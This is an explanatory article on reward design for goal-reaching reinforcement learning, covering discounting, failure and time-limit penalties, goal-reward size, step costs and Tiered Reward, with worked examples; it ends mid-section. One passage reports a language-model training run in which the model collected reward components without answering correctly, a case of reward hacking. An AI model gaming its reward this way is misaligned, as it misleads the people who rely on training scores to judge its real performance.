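# Reward design for reaching a goal in reinforcement learning, and why failure penalties can make policies too cautious

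## What it means to reach a goal in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, set by a rule that the designer writes. Engineers apply the method to robots, games, communication networks and language models. Many of these tasks have a goal that the agent either reaches or does not, such as crossing a room or writing a program that passes its tests.

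Reward design means choosing the rule that determines the agent's reward. For a goal-reaching task, the obvious rule rewards the agent only when it arrives, but designers rarely use that rule alone. They also have to decide how large the arrival reward should be relative to any penalties along the way, what happens when time runs out, and whether to penalize a crash. Engineers often warn that penalizing failure makes policies too conservative.

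### States, policies and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state, such as a robot's position and battery charge, and the agent picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the aim of training is to find a policy whose average return is as high as possible. Only the rewards represent the goal in this objective, so a policy can earn a high return without doing what the designer intended.

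Many designers discount the return. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k steps from now, and γ = 1 means no discounting. According to Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor keeps the sum finite when an episode could go on forever, and it favours reaching the goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting also amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore plans as if the interaction will last about 100 steps on average, and the reward for a goal 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its undiscounted value.

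All this assumes that the agent sees the whole state, which real agents seldom do. An agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and a door can look the same in many different places. The model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent needs memory. When the agent sees the full state, policies without memory or randomness suffice to maximise the chance of reaching a target, so *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) considers only these.

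An agent that can't observe the full state may need memory to maximize its chance of reaching the goal. Suppose a corridor has two junctions that look identical, and the agent must turn left at the first and right at the second to reach the exit. A wrong turn can't be undone. A policy without memory must go left with the same probability p at both junctions, so it reaches the exit with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A policy that remembers whether it has already passed a junction can reach the exit every time.

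In principle, the ideal memory is a belief state, which gives a probability for each place the agent might be. The agent updates it after every observation. Computing the best policy over belief states is intractable for all but small problems. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents one way around this, which is to train recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, and then extract a small controller from each network, often with only three memory states. A model-checking program can then compute exactly how well that controller performs.

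### The chance of arrival as an average return

The natural measure of success in such a task is the probability that a policy ever reaches a target state, called the reachability probability. In one of the drone tasks that Hudák's group tested, which had about 520,000 states, the extracted controllers typically reached the target with probability 0.58, compared with 0.40 for a leading solver that does not use reinforcement learning.

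A simple reward turns this probability into a return. Pay 1 on the first arrival, pay 0 at every other step, and do not discount. Each episode then has a return of either 1 or 0, so

average return = 1 × P(arrives) + 0 × P(never arrives) = P(arrives).

The policy with the highest average return is therefore the policy most likely to reach the target. Arming, Bartocci and colleagues (2018), in *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs*, state this as a proposition that covers every policy, including those with memory. It has two conditions. First, the target must be absorbing, which means that an agent that enters it stays there and collects no more reward. Otherwise an agent could leave and re-enter for a second reward, and the return would count visits instead of recording whether the agent reached the target. Second, the episode must start outside the target, because an agent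 that begins there never makes the move that earns the reward of 1. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, get the same effect by attaching the reward to the target state and sending the agent from there to a sink, a state that gives no reward.

Changing the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to another positive number G multiplies every policy's average return by G, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The size of G can affect which policy is best only when the return also includes other rewards or penalties.

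Discounting can favor a policy that reaches the goal less often. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal, a policy that always arrives after 100 steps has an expected return of 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A policy that arrives after 10 steps half the time and otherwise never has a higher expected return, 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.45, although it reaches the goal half as often. At γ = 0.995, the policy that always arrives has the higher return, 0.61 compared with 0.48.

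Hudák and colleagues met this problem on tasks that call for undiscounted success, where training without a discount broke down after several iterations. A discount factor of 0.99 changed the optimal solution significantly, and learning was unstable at 0.999, so they settled on 0.995. They then scored the finished policies by the undiscounted measure, which is the right precaution whenever the training reward differs from the real objective.

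### Why designers add to the plain reward

A reward given only on arrival is the usual example of a sparse reward, which is zero or constant at every step until the agent reaches the goal. A penalty of 1 for every move gives the agent no more information about which way to go than a reward of zero does. Until the first success, every episode looks the same to the learning algorithm. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as long aimless wandering, and notes that random exploration is unlikely to find a path that is both long and specific. If only one sequence of ten moves leads to the goal and each move has four options, a random agent finds that sequence about once in a million attempts.

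Rewarding only success works less well when the agent rarely succeeds at the start. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution, and in one experiment gave a reward of 1 for a correct video and 0 for any other. Over 1,000 training steps, success on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. Success on FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

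The training method explains the gap. It generates 16 attempts at the same puzzle and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group of 16 failures. If every attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, about 68% of the FlowFree groups would contain only failures, and more would if the successes cluster on a few easy puzzles. On the same assumption, nearly every maze group would contain both successes and failures. The sparse reward did no visible harm in the mazes, where a more elaborate reward with partial credit reached 72.2%, about the same as the sparse one.

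Language models can have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. When the run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of attempts had passed any test. The average reward was about 0.18, slightly below its level at step 16, and the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. Sparse success was one possible cause. Others were the small training set, which held only about 280 bugs, and the use of a single reward at the end of each episode, which could not show which of roughly ten commands had mattered.

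The other reason to add something to the reward is that the probability of arrival doesn't reflect how long the agent takes or what resources it uses. Without discounting, a robot that arrives after ten moves and one that arrives after ten thousand both score 1. In a finite maze with no traps, an agent that moves at random eventually finds the exit with probability 1, so it already has a perfect score and training can't improve it. A designer who cares about speed, fuel or wear has to include them in the reward, and the average return then no longer equals the reachability probability.

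### How an episode ends, and what the designer sets

An episode can end at the goal, in failure or by truncation. Failure means that the agent enters a state that ends the task, such as a crash, and can no longer reach the goal. Truncation means that a time limit stops the episode before the agent has reached the goal or failed.

Software does not always distinguish these endings. Gymnasium, a maintained library of practice environments (*Gymnasium*, 2024), reports "terminated" for both success and failure, and "truncated" for an outside limit. Its predecessor, Gym, originally had a single "done" signal for all endings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, many users treated timeouts as true endings, which caused errors in their learning algorithms.

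A deadline can also be part of the task. If a parcel is worthless after noon, not delivering it by noon counts as failure. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats such a limit as termination and requires the agent's observations to include the time remaining.

The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a small Gymnasium environment, shows all of these endings under the plain reward. A player crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. By default the ice is slippery, and a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. Reaching the far corner gives a reward of 1. Falling into a hole ends the episode with a reward of 0. On the smaller map, a limit of 100 steps truncates the episode, also with a reward of 0. The average undiscounted return is therefore the share of episodes in which the player gets across within the limit. A player who falls into a hole, runs out of time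 or never leaves the start gets the same return of 0.

With the step limit in that example, the average measures the probability of arriving within a fixed number of steps, which can never exceed the probability of arriving at all. When Hudák and colleagues test their neural networks by simulation, they similarly count an episode as a failure if it is still running at the cut-off, typically 600 steps, which makes a slow but reliable policy look worse than it is.

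Other environments penalize both time and accidents. In CliffWalking, which EnvPool's *toy text* documents, each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest safe path takes 13 steps, for a return of −13, while a single fall lowers the return to −113 or less. A fall does not end the episode, so the agent always gets another try. The same penalty of 100 can have quite different effects when failure ends the episode.

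The designer of a goal-reaching task therefore has five quantities to set.

| Quantity | When it applies | A value in use |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward, G | Once, on arrival at the target | 1 in Frozen Lake |
| Step cost, c | At every step | 1 in CliffWalking |
| Reward multiplier, m | Scales the environment's own rewards or costs before they join the sum | −1 in an obstacle-avoidance task of Hudák and colleagues, where it turns costs into negative rewards |
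| Failure penalty, F | When the agent ends in a failure state | 0 in Frozen Lake |
| Truncation penalty, T | When a time limit ends the episode | 10 in the same obstacle-avoidance task |

If every episode ends in one of the three ways and nothing is discounted, the average return is

G × P(goal) − F × P(failure) − T × P(truncation) − c × (average number of steps) + m × (average total of the environment's own rewards).

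Setting G to 1 and everything else to 0 gives back the probability of arrival, within whatever time limit applies.

### A robot, two routes and a pit

We can compute the effect of each of these quantities in a small example with fixed numbers. A robot has to reach a target across rough ground. It can stay where it is, with no penalty. It can also take a direct route of 10 moves, which succeeds with probability 0.60, or a careful route of 30 moves, which succeeds with probability 0.80. If a route fails, the robot falls into a pit and cannot climb out.

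| Choice | Moves paid for | Chance of reaching the target | Chance of the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct route | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Careful route | 30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Each move reduces the return by 1, and there is no discounting. This reduction can be a step penalty added by the designer or the environment's own penalty with a multiplier of 1, and the totals are the same either way. The robot is given these numbers, chooses once at the start and cannot change that choice on the way. If it waits, it stays where it is until the episode reaches its time limit, if there is one.

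This example artificially counts all 10 or 30 moves even when the robot ends in the pit, whereas a real robot that fell on its third move would have made only three. Failing early therefore doesn't lower the count, and the routes differ only in that the careful one takes 20 more moves and succeeds 20 percentage points more often. The example does not yet set values for G, F and T.

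## How large the goal reward should be relative to costs

The goal reward G determines how much cost is worth paying for a better chance of arrival. Suppose a route reaches the target with probability p and costs C along the way, and the designer has set no penalty for failure or for running out of time. The average return is then

G × p − C.

Raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds G/100 to this return, so G determines how much extra cost a higher chance of success is worth. With G = 200, a detour that raises the chance of arrival by one percentage point is worth taking if it adds less than 2 to the cost.

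In the robot example, every move costs 1, so the average return is 0.60G − 10 for the direct route, 0.80G − 30 for the careful route, and 0 for waiting.

| Goal reward | Wait | Direct route | Careful route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −4 | −22 | Wait |
| 40 | 0 | 14 | 2 | Direct route |
| 200 | 0 | 110 | 130 | Careful route |

The direct route becomes better than waiting once G exceeds 10/0.60, or about 17. The careful route overtakes the direct one at G = 100, because its 20 extra moves buy 20 extra percentage points, and at that price each point is worth exactly one move. In general, the more reliable of two routes is the better choice when

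G > extra cost ÷ extra probability of success.

At G = 10, the robot never sets off, although falling into the pit carries no penalty. Even a direct route that was certain to succeed would have a return of only 10 − 10 = 0. A policy that never tries may therefore result from a success reward that is too small to outweigh the cost of the trip, rather than from a failure penalty that is too large.

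### What happens when the goal reward is too small

*RLVP* (2026) tested the extreme case, in which G is zero, by training agents with penalties for how they went about a task and no reward for completing it. Task success fell to zero on every seed (each repetition of the training with different random numbers), while runs without penalties kept making progress. This follows from the arithmetic, since an agent that gains nothing by finishing does best by avoiding every penalty.

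*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports experiments in a biomechanical simulation of a person's arm that varied the weight of the success bonus while keeping the other weights fixed. In a task that required pressing the correct button, agents with a bonus weight of 0 or 0.25 typically moved towards the buttons but failed to press them. With weights of 0.5 or more, they succeeded every time, except with one of the models that penalize physical effort.

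In the button task, once the bonus was large enough, increasing it further did not improve results, and very large weights could slow learning. In a second task, which measured how well the agent stayed on a target, a bonus weight of 8 gave worse results than lower weights, including 0. The best bonus size for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same simulated arm.

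### When the goal reward is so large that cost hardly counts

Now suppose the robot can also take a long route of 130 moves that succeeds with probability 0.81. This route takes 100 more moves than the careful route and adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so it is better only if G exceeds 100/0.01 = 10,000. At exactly 10,000, both routes have an average return of 7,970. At 20,000, the long route has the higher average return, 16,070 compared with 15,970, so the robot takes more than four times as many moves to raise its chance of success from 80% to 81%.

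The right size for the goal reward depends on how much reaching the goal is worth. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives two contrasting examples. In the first, someone remembers on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. They can hire a business jet, which will almost certainly get them there in time, or take a much cheaper airline flight and risk missing the connection. The airline is the rational choice because missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket. In the second, failure can kill climbers on Mount Everest, so they may regard no finite penalty for it as large enough. They would choose the plan with the best chance of success and compare costs only between plans that are equally safe.

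Kolobov and colleagues put the price on missing the goal instead of on reaching it. In their model the agent pays a charge D if it enters a dead end, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, or if it gives up. This ranks policies in the same way as a goal reward of the same size, since

G × p = G − G × (1 − p),

and the constant G at the front is the same for every policy. The charge applies to a robot that waits as well as to one that falls into the pit. A failure penalty F is different, because the robot can avoid it by waiting.

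Kolobov and colleagues prove that every task of the kind they study has a threshold for the failure penalty D. Above it, the policies with the lowest average cost are exactly those that first maximize the probability of reaching the goal and then minimize cost. Below it, policies with the same average cost can have very different chances of success. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the first action's average cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the second's.

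The researchers knew of no principled way to choose D, but found a high enough value easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems, D = 500 always produced a policy that also put the probability of reaching the goal first. Solving the problems with this finite D was at least ten times faster than computing the probability-first policy directly.

That success doesn't make 500 a safe default for other tasks. *GUBS* (Freire and Delgado, 2017) proves that for any fixed G, there is some task in which a less reliable policy scores higher. In the robot example with G = 10,000, one extra move on the long route makes the careful route the better choice again. The proof also gives a value of G that is high enough for any particular pair of policies, which is the cost of the more reliable policy divided by the difference in their probabilities of reaching the goal. For the long route, this is 130/0.01 = 13,000.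 The exact threshold is lower, at 10,000, because the formula doesn't subtract the 30 moves that the careful route takes.

Discounting moves these thresholds and can remove them. With a discount factor of 0.995, the careful route has a higher average return than the direct one once the goal reward exceeds about 154, instead of 100. The long route never has a higher return than the careful one, because its goal reward arrives so late that it adds only about 0.42G to the average return, compared with 0.69G for the careful route. Raising G therefore widens the gap. A designer who wants the most reliable policy may have to change the discount factor, because no goal reward will produce it.

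### Limiting how much cost can matter

Freire and Delgado also object to maximizing the probability of reaching the goal before considering cost. In their river problem, a person can swim across above a waterfall or walk 10,000 meters to a bridge. Walking part of the way upstream before swimming reduces the danger from the waterfall. Under the probability-first rule, the person always walks to the bridge, however small the remaining risk of swimming and however long the walk. They argue that a decision-maker should accept a slightly higher risk of failure for a large reduction in cost.

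Their alternative, GUBS, converts cost into a utility that stays within a fixed range. Reaching the goal adds a constant, K, that is larger than the width of that range, so every run that reaches the goal ranks above every run that doesn't, whatever their costs. A policy can still trade some reliability for lower cost, because policies are ranked by their expected utility over all possible runs.

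Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 and another succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. If the agent incurs these costs whether or not it reaches the goal, an ordinary goal reward must exceed 999/0.01 = 99,900 for the agent to prefer the more reliable policy. In GUBS, with a utility range of 1, any K above 89 guarantees this preference, even if the more reliable policy's cost were a million.

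This guarantee makes the policy more complicated. The agent has to keep track of its accumulated cost, because the value of avoiding one more unit depends on that total. In simulations of the river with the strongest current, GUBS also gave a lower chance of reaching the goal than a simple penalty for missing it did at the same average cost. The trade-off improved when Freire and Delgado used a less risk-averse utility function.

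*Log2Motion* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to synthesize body movements from touchscreen logs, follows a similar principle with ordinary rewards. It keeps the total return between −1,000 and 1,000 and makes the intermediate rewards too small to outweigh the final outcome. A success and a failure can then differ by at most 2,000, so each additional percentage point of success adds at most 20 to the expected return. The agent can still accept a somewhat lower success rate if doing so improves its intermediate rewards enough.

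A small step cost is useful even when the designer cares almost entirely about reaching the goal. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) describes a choice between an action that always reaches the goal in one step and another that always reaches it through a long chain of states. Any step cost, however small, favors the one-step action.

### Exchange rates in published rewards

Many designers choose these weights without working out what trade-offs they imply. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check. The designer compares an outcome the agent can have for certain, such as staying put, with a gamble between success and failure, and calculates the chance of success at which the two have the same expected return.

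For the robot's direct route with G = 40, waiting gives 0, success gives 30 and failure gives −10. The break-even probability, the chance of success above which an attempt is worth more than waiting, is therefore 25%. Without a failure penalty, it equals the cost of the attempt divided by G, here 10/40. These rewards favor an attempt with a 30% chance of success, so a designer who would not want the robot to set off at those odds can tell before training that the rewards are wrong.

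Knox and colleagues applied the same reasoning to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a completed trip, a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. They then calculated how many kilometers per collision a car would have to drive for its return to equal that of staying parked. For all nine, this distance was shorter than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. Even the strictest function would favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real safety standards don't apply to it.

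Trial and error may explain why such rewards are published. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved acceptably. The weights may then suit only the learning algorithm and length of training that the designers used. A weak collision penalty can also look adequate if the car rarely crashes in a short test.

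*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of check into a score that measures how closely a reward function's ranking of possible behavior agrees with a person's ranking. The score can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they believe.

### The rewards in Lexpop

Lexpop, a system by Hudák and colleagues, is an example of how researchers make these choices in practice. It trains recurrent networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps using the policy's own recent attempts. These attempts come from a simulator that runs 256 copies of the task at once. Lexpop then records how each trained network acts and fits a small, checkable controller to imitate it.

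Some tasks come in thousands of versions, and the agent is not told which one it faces. For these, Lexpop searches for the version in which the controller does worst, adds it to the training set and trains again. It aims to produce a single controller whose worst result is as good as possible.

Hudák and colleagues used three kinds of training reward. In tasks where the only goal is to maximize the chance of reaching the target, the agent gets 40 when it arrives. These tasks have no costs to weigh against arrival, so the size of this reward can affect only how well the agent learns.

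In other tasks the agent reaches the goal easily, and what matters is how much reward it collects or how much cost it avoids on the way. In these tasks, the environment's rewards are multiplied by 10 and its costs by −10. The goal reward is 1 when the aim is to collect reward and 2 when the aim is to limit cost, so reaching the goal is worth a tenth of a unit of the environment's reward or a fifth of a unit of its cost. A bonus this small does little to distort the choice between policies, which makes sense when nearly all of them reach the goal.

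The hardest case is when the agent may not reach the goal and the rewards or costs along the way also matter. Three groups of tasks had their own settings.

| Task | Goal reward | Reward multiplier | Reward when time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 400 | −1 | −10 |
| Obstacles, fixed or moving | 360 | −1 | 0 |
| Rover | 160 | 1 | 0 |

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the original versions of these tasks. In Avoid, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid while adversaries patrol it. In Obstacles, it crosses a grid with obstacles whose positions it doesn't know in advance. In Rover, it schedules jobs for a Mars rover to gain as much scientific value as possible before the battery runs out.

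In a small example of the obstacle problem, Galesloot and colleagues assign a cost of 100 to entering a cell with an obstacle, after which the agent continues. A goal reward of 360 therefore offsets the cost of 3.6 collisions. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of reaching the goal is worth 3.6 units, the same as the expected cost of a 3.6% chance of hitting one obstacle.

The goal rewards are also larger than the costs the finished controllers incurred. In the worst version of each task, Lexpop's controllers had an average cost of about 161 to 163 in Avoid and 218 to 226 in the fixed-obstacle task. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal at those costs has a positive return under goal rewards of 400 and 360. With a goal reward of 100, its return would be negative, and an agent that found a safe cell and stayed there could do better.

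Hudák and colleagues found that, on the harder tasks, an agent may stay idle if the reward is too small and may neglect important parts of the task if it is too large. The robot shows both effects. It waits at G = 10, and above G = 10,000 it takes the long route almost regardless of the moves involved.

### Why the training reward should not be the final score

Hudák and colleagues scored every finished policy by the task's formal specification, without counting these training rewards. The results can therefore be compared with those of other solvers, which use the same specification without the bonus of 40 or 400.

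The training return would also be hard to interpret on its own. The robot's direct route succeeds 60% of the time whether G is 40 or 200, but its average return is 14 when G is 40 and 110 when G is 200. A designer who raised G and watched only the return could mistake this increase for a better policy.

A return that adds several rewards together can rise while the agent gets worse at the real task. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which the training reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. It traces the problem to a reward that summed separate components, which let the model earn points for its behavior without answering correctly. Changing the weights would only have changed which combination of points was easiest to collect. A larger goal reward can make correct answers more attractive, but the other points remain available, so accuracy must be measured separately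 to tell whether the model is collecting them instead.

On the original measures, Lexpop did well on most of the large tasks. In Evade, which has about 314,000 states, its controllers reached the target with probability 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.58 for SAYNT, a leading solver that searches for controllers using the full model of the task. In Intercept, they reached it with probability 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.80 for SAYNT. SAYNT did better on the smaller Rocks task, with an average cost of about 37, compared with 49 to 51 for Lexpop's controllers.

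Results were also mixed on the tasks with their own reward settings. In Avoid, Lexpop's controllers had a worst-case cost of 161 to 163, compared with 174 for the earlier method of Galesloot and colleagues. In the fixed-obstacle task, Lexpop's worst-case cost was higher, at 218 to 226 compared with 205. With moving obstacles and the same goal reward of 360, the better version of Lexpop had a cost of 87, while the earlier method had a cost of more than 2,100.

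These comparisons show that the chosen rewards were good enough to train strong controllers, but not that 360 was better than 200 or 600, because the competing solvers differ from Lexpop in much more than the reward. Hudák and colleagues report no experiment that varies only the goal reward.

Their advice about failure has the same gap. They gave no negative reward for failing a task because "it usually leads to too conservative policies", but they report no runs comparing training with and without such a penalty, so this is practical experience and not a measured result. Their agents were still punished for some bad outcomes. The environment's own costs counted against them in Avoid and Obstacles, and so did running out of time in Avoid.

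## How the form and scale of rewards affect learning speed

Some changes to a reward function change which policy is best. Others affect only whether the agent finds the best policy and how quickly, such as increasing the goal reward in a task where only reaching the goal earns a reward. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, uses the term invariance for keeping the best policy and informativeness for speeding up learning.

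An agent can learn much faster with one reward function than with another, even when both have the same best policy. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and some lava. Only about 5,000 made the intended policy the best one, and a standard learning algorithm learned that policy much faster with some of these than with others.

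### Rewarding arrival or charging for every step

A designer can pay 1 on arrival and nothing before it, or charge 1 for every step until the agent arrives. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this choice for Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If actions always have the same effect, it can then replace that estimate with

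Q(s, a) ← r + γ × (highest estimate in the next state),

where r is the reward it has just received. In the version they studied, every estimate starts at zero.

With a goal reward, the agent's value estimates stay at zero until it first reaches the goal. Until then it has no reason to prefer any action, so it wanders at random, and the time it needs to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states. For example, an agent might face 20 doors in a row, each with one button that opens it and another that sends the agent back to the first door. If the agent presses at random, getting the 20 consecutive correct presses it needs takes about 2.1 million presses on average, and each extra door doubles that number.

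With a step cost, the first press of a button lowers its estimate from 0 to −1 or less. The untried button still has an estimate of 0, so the agent prefers it the next time it stands at that door. Once the agent has tried both buttons, the best estimate at that door is negative, which lowers the estimate of the button that leads there. The agent therefore moves away from places it has exhausted and towards places with untried actions. Sowerby and colleagues summarise the result as needing on the order of |A||S|² steps to reach the goal, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the doors, 2 × 21² is about 900, so the agent needs at most some fixed multiple of 900 steps.

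*Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), by the same two researchers, shows that this worst-case bound is about as good as possible. If the number of available actions grows with the number of states n, the bound becomes proportional to n³. In some layouts, any algorithm that must try actions to learn their effects can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 steps for 20 states. An agent that also builds a map and plans with it never has to do worse than Q-learning, and in some layouts it does much better.

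These guarantees assume that actions have fixed effects and that the agent can get from every state to every other. A task with a pit breaks the second assumption, because an agent that falls in can't go back and try a different action. The guarantees also assume that the agent keeps its estimates in a table, where each one changes separately. In a neural network, an update for one action also shifts the estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

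Choosing between the two forms doesn't change the best policy if the designer discounts and an agent that never arrives keeps paying for its steps. An arrival after k moves gives a return of γᵏ⁻¹ under the goal reward. Under the step cost, the return is

−(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹) = −1/(1 − γ) + γ/(1 − γ) × γᵏ⁻¹.

The second return is a fixed number plus a positive multiple of the first, so both rank policies in the same way.

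Without discounting, the step cost has an advantage when there are traps. Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, consider robots that can get stuck on steep slopes or staircases. They show that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, an undiscounted step cost makes such a plan the best one. A trapped robot incurs the step cost forever, so any plan that risks a trap has an infinite expected cost. With discounting, neither form of reward has this property. The guarantee also requires the step cost to continue after the robot gets stuck, but many simulators end the episode at that point.

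### The action gap

Even after the agent has found the goal, it still has to estimate the values of actions to learn which are better, and its estimates contain errors. The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If the gap is small, a small error can make the agent rank the wrong action first.

Sowerby and colleagues computed this gap for a chain of 60 states in which the agent starts at the left end and has to walk to the right end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the smallest gap in the chain was about

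- 0.0024 with a reward of 1 at the goal,
- 0.0485 with a cost of 1 for every step,
- 0.0509 with both.

Q-learning learned at a similar speed with the step cost and with the combination, and more slowly with the goal reward alone.

The gap is smallest at the start, 59 moves from the goal, where a step to the left wastes one move. Under the goal reward, the wasted move delays a reward worth only 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485 and reduces its value by 5%. Under the step cost, the gap is 20 times larger, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A goal reward of 20 would therefore produce the same gap as the step cost. The comparison is fair only because Sowerby and colleagues limited all rewards to between −1 and 1.

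A larger goal reward would not provide the other benefit of step costs, though, because all the agent's estimates would still be zero until it first reached the goal. This matters less in this chain than with the 20 doors. A random walk reaches the right end after about 3,500 moves on average, because a wrong move sets the agent back only one step instead of all the way to the start.

Extra rewards on the way to the goal help only if their sizes are right. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals along the chain and gave each the same reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary step. Q-learning then learned more slowly than with no subgoals at all. When an optimisation program chose subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal, learning was much faster. With rewards chosen by the same program, the agent in the lava grid preferred the intended action on 88,364 of 100,000 steps,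 compared with 83,666 under the textbook rewards. The program needs a full model of the environment, which the designer of a real task seldom has.

### Tiered Reward

Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, give a rule that doesn't require such a model. The designer only has to sort states into tiers from worst to best. With three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), where an obstacle or a goal ends the task, the rewards must satisfy

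obstacle reward < ordinary reward/(1 − γ) < goal reward.

The middle term is the discounted total reward from moving among ordinary states forever. Reaching the goal must be worth more than that, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less.

Rewards can produce a bad policy even when lava has the lowest reward and the goal has the highest. Suppose that γ is 0.9, lava gives −1, an ordinary step gives −0.9 and the goal gives 0. Wandering forever gives a discounted total of −0.9/0.1 = −9, so the agent does better by ending the episode in lava than by wandering. Zhou and colleagues sampled 1,000 sets of rewards with this ordering, and 90.5% of them led to a policy that was worse than some other policy in every respect they considered.

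A policy is worse than another, or dominated by it, if at every point in time it is no more likely to have reached the goal and at least as likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs at some point. Tiered Reward guarantees that no policy dominates the one with the highest return. The inequalities ensure that the later a policy reaches the goal, the less this adds to its return, and the later it hits an obstacle, the less this subtracts. A policy that dominated the one with the highest return would therefore have an even higher return, which is impossible.

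A policy can still be too cautious under this guarantee. In the robot example, no route dominates waiting, because every route carries some risk of the pit. Rewards of 1 for the target, 0 for every step and −10 for the pit satisfy the inequalities. Before discounting, the direct route then has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 = −3.4 and the careful route 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Waiting earns 0, so the optimal policy is never to set off.

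With more than three tiers, all the rewards are zero or negative, and each tier's reward must be lower than the next tier's reward divided by 1 − γ. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order. Q-learning learned faster with the tiered rewards than with a step cost of 1 and a reward of 1 at the goal. PPO also learned fastest with tiers in three small navigation tasks. Part of that advantage comes from the information tiers give about progress, which a plain step cost doesn't provide.

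With γ = 0.9, each tier's reward is more than ten times as negative as that of the tier above it, so with nine tiers the lowest reward is about 11 million times the size of the one just below the goal. Deep learning algorithms usually need rewards in a narrow range, and scaling these rewards to between −1 and 0 leaves the upper tiers almost indistinguishable. In one of the three navigation tasks, PPO did best with five tiers and got worse with seven and nine, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to this scaling.

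### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a designer adds the same number b to the reward at every step. Without discounting, an episode of N steps then has

new return = old return + b × N,

change in the difference between two policies = b × (difference in their average lengths).

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. If episode lengths vary, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong episodes, and a negative one encourages it to end them early.

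The robot example shows both effects. Suppose the goal reward is 40, the time limit is 100 steps, and entering the pit ends the episode without a penalty. The robot can wait, take either of the two routes, or step straight into the pit on its first move.

| Constant added | Wait | Direct route | Careful route | Step into the pit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 14 | 2 | −1 | Direct route |
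| +1 | 100 | 24 | 32 | 0 | Wait |
| −2 | −200 | −6 | −58 | −3 | Step into the pit |

When episodes can be long, even a small positive reward on every step can lead the agent to avoid the goal. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat derive the condition for a discounted task in which every ordinary step gives the same reward r. The goal reward must exceed r/(1 − γ), or the agent does better by never reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, r must be below 0.01.

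### A shift as a different starting estimate

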